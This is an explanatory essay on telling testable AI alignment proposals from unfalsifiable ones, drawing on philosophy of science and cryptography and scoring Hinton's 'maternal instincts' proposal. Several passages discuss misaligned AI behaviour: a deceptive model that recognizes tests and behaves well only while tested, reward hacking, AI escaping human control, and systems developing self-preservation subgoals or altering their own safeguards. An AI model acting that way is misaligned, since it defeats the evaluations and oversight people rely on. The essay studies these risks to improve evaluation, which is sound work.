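# Telling serious AI alignment proposals apart from unfalsifiable ones

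## What an alignment proposal claims and when it is unfalsifiable

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. The term covers modest cases, such as a chatbot that flatters people when its makers wanted accurate answers, but most of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research has to come before it. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape human control and cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned these concerns into engineering questions. These included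 reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

An alignment proposal is a plan for making a system do what people intend, and it may offer a goal, a method or a kind of evidence. The goal in coherent extrapolated volition is for the AI to pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge is a method based on the hope that the honest side will have the advantage. Researchers who look inside a model for signs of what it represents are seeking evidence of whether the training worked.

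People often talk past each other about alignment proposals because one side is defending a goal while the other is asking for a method. A goal fails if there is a counterexample, a concrete and possible situation in which a system that pursued the goal perfectly would still do something terrible. Finding one doesn't require an experiment. A method fails when people follow it and get a system that doesn't pursue the goal. Evidence fails when it would look the same whether or not the system was safe.

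### Why a proposal is hard to judge

Engineers mostly learn by building a version, seeing how it fails, and fixing the fault in the next one. Much of this is impossible with superintelligence, most obviously because the system does not exist yet. Researchers can try a method on present models, but they then need a transfer argument, which is a reason to think the result is evidence about far more capable systems, and they must defend that argument separately.

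Failure may also be irreversible, since people may not get a second attempt if a misaligned superintelligence takes control. This makes it too dangerous to directly test the claim they would most like to check.

The remaining difficulty is specific to capable AI. A bridge carries the same load whether or not anyone is inspecting it, but a model that can tell a test from real use, and has aims its developers would not approve of, has a reason to behave well only during the test. We would therefore expect good behavior under test from both an aligned model and a sufficiently clever misaligned one.

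### Falsifiability and its troubles

The best-known account of what makes a theory testable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

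Popper objected that Adler's psychological theory could explain any behavior. If one man drowned a child and another gave his life to save the child, the theory said that both suffered from feelings of inferiority, the first needing to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly shifted, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He added that confirmations count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that someone who did not know the theory would have expected a different result.

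The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will come to care about people is unfalsifiable because it is compatible with every result that anyone could observe. Its defenders can count a model that treats people well as confirmation, and say that a model that does not was not yet intelligent enough. By contrast, the claim that a certain training method will cut a model's rate of lying on a fixed set of questions from ten percent to below one percent could be shown to be false within days.

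A failed prediction alone can't refute a hypothesis because, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the 20th century, a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a physicist has to add auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else to derive a prediction. If the prediction fails, then the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief by changing enough others, if necessary by deciding that a conflicting observation was a hallucination.

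Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 found Neptune. They tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was also off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Mercury's orbit was only explained later, by Einstein's theory of general relativity.

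When an alignment team's prediction fails, the team may not know whether its method is at fault. Suppose it predicts that its training will make a model honest, and the trained model lies. The method may not work, but it is also possible that the model was too small, the training data contained errors, or the question was ambiguous and the "lie" was a misunderstanding. Because any of these other explanations could be true, the team can comfortably blame one of them instead of the method.

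Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offered a way to tell good excuses from bad ones. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) judged whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Even the best programmes have unexplained failures; Newton's theory could not properly account for the moon's motion when Newton published it. Lakatos's test is whether a programme predicts facts that nobody expected. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate, from a short stretch of a comet's path, that the comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose supporters made bold predictions that failed and then explained each failure after the event.

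The same test applies to a scheme in which people judge an AI's work with the help of another AI. Suppose the judges do worse than the scheme's inventors expected, and the inventors say the judges were tired. If the inventors then predict how much better judges will do when rested, on tasks that nobody has tried yet, and the prediction comes true, the excuse was justified. If they blame the software for the next failure and the instructions for the one after that, and no excuse ever leads to a new prediction, the programme is degenerating.

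Lakatos also wanted people to be lenient with young programmes, which "may take decades" to get going, and thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating one as long as its record stayed public. This seems fair but is hard to apply, because he set no point at which to give up on a programme, and there may not be decades to develop a plan for superintelligence.

In 1983, Larry Laudan called the question of how to separate science from pseudoscience uninteresting and, judging by its history, intractable, and he advised people to drop the word "pseudoscience". Many philosophers still work on the question, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most now agree that Popper's criterion, falsifiability, does not answer it. A prophet who names the day on which the world will end has made a falsifiable prediction, and a plan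 to make a model truthful by adding horoscopes to its training data is falsifiable too. A theorem about idealized agents may yield no predictions about any actual model and still expose an error in an alignment plan.

The complaint of unfalsifiability still has some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* notes that people agree much more about particular cases of pseudoscience than about general criteria, and Hansson (2025) kept that judgment when revising the entry. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton treats unfalsifiability as a possible symptom of weak evidence or of an effort to dodge refutation. It is therefore a reason to examine a proposal more closely, by asking several separate questions about it instead of seeking one verdict.

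### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo focuses on the test rather than the theory. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have found any flaws the claim had. If a method was almost certain to produce agreement whether or not the claim was true, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

Her example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins said their model could predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. The usual check on such a model is to hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. A student later reported that the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at another cancer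 center, repeated the work with the held-back data kept properly separate and found that the predictions were no better than chance. Potti replied that they had not used his method. This is another example of Duhem's problem, and in this case it put patients at risk.

The severity of a test matters when a model might behave well only while tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned model passes a set of safety tests 99 times in 100, and that a deceptive model, which recognizes the tests, passes 97 times in 100. Someone who started with even odds that the model was deceptive should, after a pass, still put the chance at 97/(99 + 97), or about 49.5 percent. Running ten thousand more tests of the same kind will not help if the model recognizes those too. It might help to train a model with a hidden flaw on purpose and see whether the tests catch it. If they catch nine planted flaws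 in ten, a pass is some evidence that a model has no hidden flaws, at least of the kinds that were planted.

Some philosophers and statisticians deny that severity should matter to inference. Mayo (2025) addresses their argument from the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence data provide about a hypothesis depends only on how probable the data are if it is true, compared with how probable they are if a rival is true. Results the test could have produced but didn't are therefore irrelevant. Both sides agree about the deceptive model, since 99 against 97 is a weak ratio on either view. They disagree about a tester who keeps collecting results until the tally looks good. Mayo would treat the result as weaker evidence for that reason, while a strict follower of the likelihood principle would consider only the tally.

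A poorly tested claim may still be true, and even probable. Physicists thought the Higgs particle very likely existed well before they had good tests of it, which came around 2012. An alignment method that has passed only weak tests may also work well, but nobody yet has good grounds for relying on it.

### Unfalsifiable, untestable for now, or vague

Critics use "unfalsifiable" for several complaints that call for different remedies. Popper's own examples are a good way of separating them.

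Some claims are unfalsifiable in principle. Popper put the theories of Freud and Adler in this group because no human behavior could contradict them. The claim about the sufficiently intelligent AI belongs there too, as long as its defenders treat every failure as a lack of intelligence. Such a claim can be tested only if someone changes it, for example by specifying in advance how intelligent the AI must be. Better instruments will not help. Changing the claim may be worth doing, since Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler saw was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology.

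Other claims are untestable only for now. Popper conceded that the instruments of the day could not settle the tests of Einstein's theory with complete assurance, but it was clear what would refute the theory. Much of alignment is in this position. "This training method will keep a superintelligence honest" would be refuted by a superintelligence that had the training and lied. But the decisive test may be the catastrophe itself, so a claim can be falsifiable in principle even though nobody should try to falsify it directly. Such a claim has to be judged by tests on weaker systems and by the transfer argument that connects those systems to stronger ones.

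Other claims are merely vague. Popper argued that astrologers protect their prophecies by wording them so loosely that they can hardly fail. "The model will respect human values" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify whose values, in which situations, or what would count as disrespect. An easy remedy is to ask the author what the claim means. A serious author can usually answer, and the answer may show that the claim was testable all along or that it had no definite meaning.

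A testable claim can also become unfalsifiable. Popper thought that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out to be false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until nothing could refute it. The same could happen to a bold alignment proposal through a series of clarifications, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### Whether the field is scientific

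This feeds a dispute about whether AI safety research, which includes alignment, is scientific at all. In *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) distinguishes two senses of "not scientific". In the first, the scientific method can't test a field's claims. In the second, a field proposes something that breaks a basic rule of science, as a perpetual motion machine does, or rejects the scientific view of the world, as homeopathy does. Masley grants that the case for existential danger from AI is unscientific in the first sense, but says the same is true of economics, nuclear deterrence theory and military forecasts about a war with China. Masley finds nothing unscientific about it in the second sense, since it treats minds as wholly physical. Masley's complaint is that critics establish the first point and then talk as if they had established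 the second.

Masley also thinks that the popular version of Popper is too strict for physics. Newton's first law says that an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. If an experimenter removes every known force and the velocity still changes, the sensible conclusion is that there is some force the experimenter has missed. No single experiment could have overturned the law, and it took relativity, a better overall account, to move people away from it. (Lakatos held much the same view: no refutation without a better theory.)

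This is a reasonable defense of forecasts, which are also accused of being unfalsifiable, as in the company Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It is a weaker defense of alignment proposals. A government can sensibly prepare for a war that may never come, based on a forecast that nobody can test. Switching on a superintelligence based on a plan that nobody had tried to break would be much less sensible, because a failed plan would do more harm than unneeded war preparations, and because whoever proposes the plan is asking others to trust it.

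Another question is how strict the standards should be. In *Science and speculation* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court, which throws out rumors even though a rumor is sometimes good evidence. Cotra accepts that this makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, perhaps eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. The benefit is that people who start from very different beliefs get a set of facts they can agree on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would move alignment research closer to the court's standard. It turns essays by Nora Ammann into explicit rules, including preregistration, in which researchers state their predictions and methods before running an experiment, and a requirement that claims stay in proportion to the evidence.

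Some alignment researchers pull the other way. They argue that science and engineering lose many of their usual guarantees when the thing under study does not exist, and that the field therefore has to borrow unusual ways of knowing from wherever it can, theoretical computer science above all. Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is already hard. The same reasoning applies to Goodhart's law, the observation that when people push hard on a stand-in for what they want, the stand-in and the real thing come apart. One might object that human values keep changing, so that there is no fixed "real thing" for the law to be about. But if hitting a fixed target is already this difficult, a moving one should be no easier. (Whether the moving target really is harder is itself in dispute.)

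Another borrowed idea is the barrier result, a proof that a certain family of techniques cannot settle a question by itself. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis plays a similar part in alignment, though it is an argument and not a proof. It holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with a very wide range of goals. The thesis leaves open whether alignment is possible, but it challenges any plan that expects good goals to follow from intelligence alone, including the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will come to care about people. No experiment could refute that claim as its defenders first stated it, but they still need to explain what, besides intelligence, would make the AI care.

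## Five questions for judging a proposal

Readers can ask five questions about a new alignment proposal: how specific is its mechanism, how does it handle the hardest step, what does it predict, have others tried to break it, and do tests on present systems tell us about stronger ones? Nobody has published these as a set. On mechanism, a 2022 alignment contest required entrants to describe their methods precisely. The question about the hardest step comes from an essay by Yudkowsky, and the one about predictions comes from Popper and Mayo. On attempts to break a proposal, cryptographers have long relied on other people to attack their ciphers. The last question arises because nobody can yet test anything on a superintelligence.

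| Question | 0 (absent) | 1 (partial) | 2 (met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity: could a competent stranger build or run it without guessing what the author meant? | It names an aim or a quality but no procedure. | It gives a procedure, but a stranger would have to guess at important parts. | A stranger could build or run it or, if it is a goal, work out what it implies in a given case. |
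| Key step: does it answer the step that experts think hardest, without which the rest is useless? | It passes over the step or assumes that someone will manage it. | It answers part of the difficulty. | It answers the reason for thinking the step can't be done, and no known counterexample defeats the answer. |
| Testable predictions: does it predict a result that rival explanations don't expect and that could fail to appear? | No result would count against it. | Some result would, but rivals expect nearly the same, or the author settled the criteria after seeing the data. | The author stated such a result beforehand. |
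| Adversarial evaluation: have people with no stake in it tried to make it fail, under rules fixed beforehand? | Only the author and close colleagues have tested it. | Outsiders have tried to break it, but informally or only in part. | Outsiders have tried to break all of it under agreed rules, and anyone can read the results. |
| Transfer argument: why should tests on present systems tell us about more capable ones? | The author gives no reason. | The author says what would have to stay true as systems improve, without evidence that it will. | There is evidence that it does stay true, from systems of several different strengths. |

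*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, uses the same three levels. It also uses the same rule for doubtful cases, which is to give the lower score unless the evidence for the higher one is explicit.

An author's reputation doesn't affect the scores. High scores mostly mean that other people can find out whether a proposal works, not that it does, so a bold prediction earns a 2 even if it later turns out to be wrong. The exception is the key step, where the score depends on the quality of the answer. Adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake, because a plan with full marks on everything except the key step is still useless as a plan, though parts of it may be worth keeping.

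### Mechanism specificity

The other questions are hard to answer about a vague proposal. Suppose someone proposes to make a model honest by rewarding it for honest answers. A stranger trying this would have to guess who decides which answers are honest, and what those judges should do when they can't tell. Two strangers would probably build two different systems. If both systems lied, the proposer could say that neither was what they had proposed, much as Anil Potti said of the people who failed to reproduce his Duke results.

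A proposal can be long without being specific. Forty pages of diagrams can describe every part of a system except the one that makes it work. A part that the author keeps secret, even for good reasons, counts the same as a missing part, because a stranger can't build it in either case.

### The key step

In Aesop's fable, some mice plan to hang a bell on the cat so that they can hear it coming. They are delighted until an old mouse asks who will put the bell on. In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky (2026) draws the lesson that there is often one especially difficult or impossible step on the way to a goal, and that the rest of the plan is useless until someone overcomes it.

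His main example is a spaceship engine. On an internet mailing list in the 1990s, a man he calls Mr. L described a drive that would push a ship forward without throwing anything backward. Weights ran around the inside of a wheel, speeding up at the top and slowing down at the bottom, so they moved faster on one side than on the other. Mr. L thought this would pull the ship toward the faster side. Others pointed out that whatever speeds the weights up and slows them down gets an equal push in the opposite direction, which cancels the gain. Mr. L replied that he had designed "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling exactly. He said he had a spreadsheet that showed a net thrust, but he wouldn't share it because the compensators were his trade secret.

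Yudkowsky argues that we can be sure the spreadsheet contains a mistake without seeing it. Conservation of momentum holds for each interaction between a machine's parts. It isn't just a pattern in how whole machines have behaved so far, which a cleverer machine might break. A spreadsheet based on known physics therefore adds up a column of zeros, and the total is zero however the column is arranged. If Mr. L had claimed to have found new physics and offered to show a hovering prototype, he might conceivably have been right. But he claimed to have done it with ordinary parts, so he should have been able to point to a single interaction that produced momentum from nothing.

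In an email from 1997, Carl Feynman recalled a similar case. People sometimes asked his father, the physicist Richard Feynman, whether a perpetual motion machine was a good investment. One such machine would supposedly extract heat from the air and use it to run a generator. The builders had finished half of it, and that half worked as far as they could test it. Father and son went through the very complicated plans and found a "heat exchanger" that was supposed to take in warm freon and cool air and put out hot freon and cold air. Heat does not flow from a cooler thing to a warmer one unaided, so no such device is possible. It was in the half that nobody had built yet. (Carl Feynman says that these are childhood memories which he hasn't checked.)

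Someone could truthfully have told the investors in that machine that it was half finished and had passed every test. An alignment team can honestly give similar reports if it makes steady progress on everything except the key step.

So Yudkowsky wants to hear one fairly simple idea that answers the main difficulty before he hears any details. In his continuation of the fable, the old mouse explains the difficulty. A mouse would need about five seconds to fasten the bell, but the cat kills any nearby mouse within half a second, so the mouse is too slow by a factor of ten. The young mouse proposes a bell that rings even when it is upside down, and glow-in-the-dark paint for the collar. These might be improvements, but they don't address the factor of ten. The old mouse goes off to consider whether someone could bell the cat while it sleeps. Nobody knows where the cat sleeps, or whether it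 sleeps at all, but a sleeping cat would at least be close to the ground and slow to react.

Someone who tries many versions of a design, judges each with some error, and keeps the one that looks best will tend to choose one they have overestimated. Yudkowsky adds that the error is usually larger for more complicated designs, which makes complexity a reason for suspicion. He suspects this happened to Mr. L, who may have noticed the flaw himself and then added compensators until he could no longer see why the drive would fail.

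Yudkowsky also warns that demanding a simple answer can be unfair. He imagines the prosecutor at the 1925 Scopes trial, which concerned the teaching of evolution, insisting that the defense say exactly when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. The correct answer involves many small changes, and the prosecutor would dismiss it as the kind of complicated story that can conceal errors.

Readers of the essay argued about when the demand is fair. The commenter cousin_it proposed that it is fair only when the critic can name an invariant, meaning something that stays the same at every step, and asks which step breaks it. Another reader thought this too narrow. The second law of thermodynamics isn't a conservation law, since entropy can rise, but one can still ask the inventor of a perpetual motion machine where entropy goes down. Someone else noted that the rule about the cat only summarizes what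 has happened to mice who went near it. The mice could build a trap that puts the bell on with no mouse present, or persuade the cat's owners to do it, without breaking the rule. A further objection was that a critic can call any problem an "invariant" by saying that it remains unsolved, so cousin_it's condition would rule nothing out.

The last objection shows that a critic who names an invariant must also say why the step looks impossible, in enough detail that someone could answer. The old mouse gives that detail with the five seconds and the half second, but a prosecutor who only repeats that monkeys have monkeys gives none. Scorers likewise shouldn't give the key step a 0 unless they can state the difficulty. Alignment has no law as solid as conservation of momentum. Its difficulties are more like the cat's speed, so a 0 means that the author hasn't answered the difficulty, and leaves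 open whether anyone could.

### Testable predictions

Mayo's point that a pass means little if a flawed method would probably have passed too can be put in numbers. Suppose we think a proposed method has a 20 percent chance of working. Its author runs a test that a working method passes 95 percent of the time, and the method passes. If a method that doesn't work would pass 90 percent of the time, then

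(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 21 percent.

We have learned almost nothing. If a method that doesn't work would pass only 10 percent of the time, the result is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70 percent.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 200 work, and 190 of those pass each test. On the easy test, 720 of the 800 that don't work also pass, so the good ones are hard to pick out. Only 80 of those 800 pass the hard test.

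Failing the easy test would also change our estimate less. The estimate would fall from 20 percent to about 11, compared with between 1 and 2 if the method failed the hard test. An author who chooses the easy test therefore has little to gain from passing, but also risks less by failing.

Passing the easy test 42 times would provide as much evidence as passing the hard test once, but only if the tests were independent, which repeated tests of the same kind seldom are.

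The starting estimate matters too. If we had put the chance at 1 percent because the key step looked nearly impossible, passing the hard test would raise it only to about 9 percent. So someone who thinks the author hasn't understood the main problem may reasonably be unimpressed by a good experiment.

The hardest number to find is how often a method that doesn't work would pass the test. Authors tend to report only how their own model did, so readers have to guess how other models would have done. Suppose a team trains a model to be honest and then asks it whether it would ever lie. The model says no, but so would most models, including one that lies often. The team could instead teach several models a fact, reward them for hiding it, give only some of them the honesty training, and predict how many in each group will admit to the fact when asked. The missing number is the share of models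 without the honesty training that admit to it. A proposal earns a 2 if its author commits to such a prediction before running the test.

### Adversarial evaluation

Cryptographers learned long ago not to trust an inventor's opinion of a cipher. Bruce Schneier notes in *Schneier's Law* that Charles Babbage remarked in 1864 on how convinced people were of their own skill at cryptography. Schneier (1998) saw about two new amateur ciphers a week, and he wrote a memo to their inventors in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He told them that anyone can create an algorithm that "he himself can't break", but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying.

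The memo asks amateurs to describe the cipher in standard notation, compare it with existing ones, show why each major known attack fails against it, and publish it. Above all, Schneier advises them to start by breaking other people's ciphers. He says the strength of his own cipher, Twofish, comes from the analysis rather than the design, since his team spent over a thousand hours attacking it. He also tells of an amateur who kept pestering a cryptographer with a cipher, making a small change each time the cryptographer broke it. Eventually the cryptographer laid out three envelopes, each containing a different attack, and told him to take one and not return until he had found the other two, and the amateur never came back.

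Repeated repairs can make a flawed design worse by making its flaws harder to find. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client with no training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third, but could not break the fourth in the 40 hours that the contract paid for. The client was satisfied, but he now had a cipher whose flaws were harder to find and a written report that nobody had found them. Schneier concludes that a review can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. He still thinks that most good systems became good by being broken and fixed, provided that this happens in public and goes on for long enough.

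Even that can fail, as it did with SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. SIKE had spent years in a public competition run by the US standards agency NIST and had just reached the fourth round. Then, in the summer of 2022, Castryck and Decru broke it using a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). Their program recovered a key from the smallest version meant for real use in about an hour on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of roughly 2, 8 and 20 hours for the stronger versions. Another candidate, Rainbow, had been broken months earlier. Some relatives of SIKE survived, as the security newsletter Feisty Duck pointed out.

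SIKE would have scored 2 for adversarial evaluation the day before it was broken, so a 2 guarantees little. But the competition worked as intended, because SIKE's designers had published every detail and outsiders could attack the actual scheme. They broke it before people depended on it.

The comparison with alignment is imperfect, mainly because a codebreaker knows when an attack has worked, as Castryck and Decru did when they recovered the key. Someone who gets a model to say something alarming may have found a serious flaw or only an odd phrase, and someone who finds nothing wrong may be testing a model that hides its flaws. The rules therefore need a definition of a break beforehand, which is harder to write for honesty than for a secret key.

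Independent checks seem to be rare in alignment research. Navaie's paper proposes a code of eight research norms, including independent checking of a paper's central claim. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

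Navaie also audited eight influential papers against the whole code. A second person scored three of them and agreed with Navaie on 83 percent of the 24 scores. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than guessing. This suggests that people can apply such a scale fairly consistently, though three papers is very few. In Navaie's figures, the average score for independent verification was between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups of papers, and zero only for papers on red-teaming, yet Navaie's summary describes it as near zero in every group. This discrepancy makes the results harder to interpret, so the pilot is better evidence that independent checks are rare, even with a sample of ten.

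### The transfer argument

Cryptographers also study weak systems to learn about strong ones. Schneier's team broke simplified versions of Twofish to find out how much safety margin the full version had. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, and Sutherland showed that the new attack could break it in under five minutes. Anyone could use the times for that version and four larger ones to see how the difficulty grew and estimate how the attack would do against an untested version.

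Alignment researchers can do something similar by trying a method on small, medium and large models to see whether the benefit holds up. But a trend can end abruptly once models are capable enough to recognize a test. Researchers could then see good results on weaker models without learning whether the method works on more capable ones.

A transfer argument therefore has to name the condition that makes the method work, not just say that the method has worked so far. For example, if a method depends on people noticing when a model lies to them, researchers can measure how often people notice as models become more capable. A falling rate would be a warning. Naming the condition earns a 1, and evidence about it across a range of models earns a 2. Such evidence can't prove that the condition will hold for a superintelligence, but it can show if the condition is already failing in present models.

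### A worked example: maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested at a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". Egan reported the speech for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Hinton thinks companies that try to keep AI submissive will fail, because systems much smarter than people will find ways around any restriction. He expects any intelligent AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants AI systems that still care about people after becoming much more capable than them.

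Hinton said it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically, so the proposal scores 0 on mechanism specificity. He deserves credit for being open about that.

It does better on the key step. If the difficulty is that a superintelligence could escape any control, Hinton has the kind of short answer Yudkowsky asks for: a system that wants people to flourish has no reason to use its abilities against them. He also argues that the care would last. Most of the AI mothers, he said, would not want to get rid of the instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This is a real argument, since anyone who cares about a child has a reason to refuse a pill that would end the caring. But it applies only once the machine cares, and getting a machine to want the right things is the alignment problem itself. "Most" is also worrying if a single exception could do great harm. A 1 seems fair, though a strict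 judge might give 0.

The other three scores are 0. Hinton did not say what we should expect to see in any existing model if he was right. He proposed no method for anyone to attack, and without tests on present systems there were no results to transfer. The analogy with mothers shows that evolution has produced lasting care at least once, in animals that also had hormones, relatives and social pressure. That is some reason for hope, but we can't learn from it what training would have a similar effect on a neural network.

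The proposal first needs a definition of "care". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that caring about something is morally neutral, because drug cartels care about their operations just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. It also discusses the fear that a caregiving AI could spoil people until they can no longer do much for themselves. An AI that kept people safe, comfortable and helpless would be a counterexample to the goal, even if its training had worked perfectly. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a related complaint at the same conference, saying that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. A serious version of the proposal would have to specify when a caring AI should let people make their own mistakes.

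The idea next needs a procedure. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." A year later, Balogh made a detailed attempt in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), using a very small artificial world. A few people get thirsty and ask for water, and a program that Balogh calls the child has two time steps to serve each request. It can bring water, do a task of its own for a reward, or replace the water, which is sometimes poisoned. A "mother" network supervises the child only during training.

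Balogh decides in advance what counts as harm, with poisoning the worst and a missed request less bad. The child learns to rate each action by the harm it could no longer rule out after taking it, with higher ratings for less harm. A veto then removes every action rated below one half, or all but the least harmful if none reaches that level. The child chooses whichever remaining action brings the most reward. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Working on its own task would hurt nobody immediately, but the child would then not have enough time to both replace the water and deliver it. The veto therefore allows the child only to replace the water.

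Two of Balogh's results bear directly on Hinton's hope. The first is a proof that if neither a program's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, it learns in exactly the same way whatever we label as harmful. Someone therefore has to build care into such a program. The second is that weak care can fail. If the child only marks harmful actions down by a small percentage, a large enough reward for its own task will outweigh the reduction, so Balogh uses a veto instead. For example, at a discount of 1 percent and a reward of 10 per step, neglecting a thirsty person is worth 189.56 to the child and helping is worth 184.48.

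The tests were encouraging, with no avoidable harm in 486 episodes after further learning, but one trial failed the criteria Balogh had registered beforehand. Two of those criteria were badly chosen, and one of them allowed less harm than even a perfect player would have caused in that world. Judged only by avoidable harm, four of the five runs were perfect. Balogh rightly says plainly that this way of judging the trial came after the results. A new trial with better criteria would show whether the criteria were really to blame for the failure.

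Balogh also found that the guarantee fails if two people ask for water at once or if the supply can run out, because the child's old ratings then allow harmful actions. The guarantee assumes that nothing tampers with the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it. Hinton has become less sure that a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code. He questioned this in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which cites the news agency EFE.

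| Question | Hinton's proposal, August 2025 | With Balogh's work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 0 | 1 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer argument | 0 | 1 |

Specificity gets only a 1 because a stranger could run Balogh's program but would not know how to do the same with a large language model. The transfer score rests on a definite condition that Balogh gives. The guarantee would carry over if a large model's decisions depended only on an accurate summary of who needs help and what each action would do to them. Balogh leaves open whether any large model forms such a summary, but researchers could look for one in existing models. To go further, they could train some models to care about people and others only to obey, offer both a reward for altering their own instructions, and predict beforehand that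 only the first group will leave the protections for people unchanged. They would also have to rule out that the models had recognized the test. To raise the remaining zero, somebody other than Balogh would have to try to make a caring model do harm.

### Whether young ideas deserve protection

One objection is that these questions are too harsh on new ideas. Hinton was speaking at a conference, and almost any good idea would have scored badly in its first week. Lakatos wanted people to be lenient with young research programmes for this reason. The questions may also favor work that is easy to test over work on the hardest problems. For example, the young mouse could have given precise instructions for the glow-in-the-dark paint, predicted how far away it would be visible, and invited other mice to check, while the old mouse had only a vague thought about a sleeping cat.

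Much of this is right, and it is a reason to use the scores carefully. A low score is a reason not to rely on a proposal yet, but a poor reason to stop working on it, especially if the idea addresses the key step. Navaie similarly asks for more evidence as more depends on a claim. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, list what they don't know, and disclose conflicts of interest. Once they claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe, they need outsiders to replicate it or try to break it, and a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a system has to meet the full code. By that standard, Hinton did little wrong in his speech, except for calling this the only good outcome, which was a strong claim for an idea with no method.

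It is less clear that young ideas need protection from criticism. A new idea may need years before anyone can fairly expect results from it, but the old mouse's question takes a minute to ask and could save the young mouse months of work on paint. Inventors who put off such questions also tend to grow more attached to their plans and add more compensators. Despite his impatience, Yudkowsky thinks critics have a duty to listen, because otherwise they won't notice when an inventor does have the answer.

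Experts also don't have time to read every proposal. Schneier admits that cryptographers mostly look at ciphers from people they have heard of, and that this may seem unfair because amateurs occasionally design strong ones. Reputation is a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but it is weak evidence that a particular cipher is secure. He advises unknown designers to make their names by breaking published ciphers, and an unknown alignment researcher could do the same by finding a counterexample to a well-known proposal.

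## Coherent extrapolated volition

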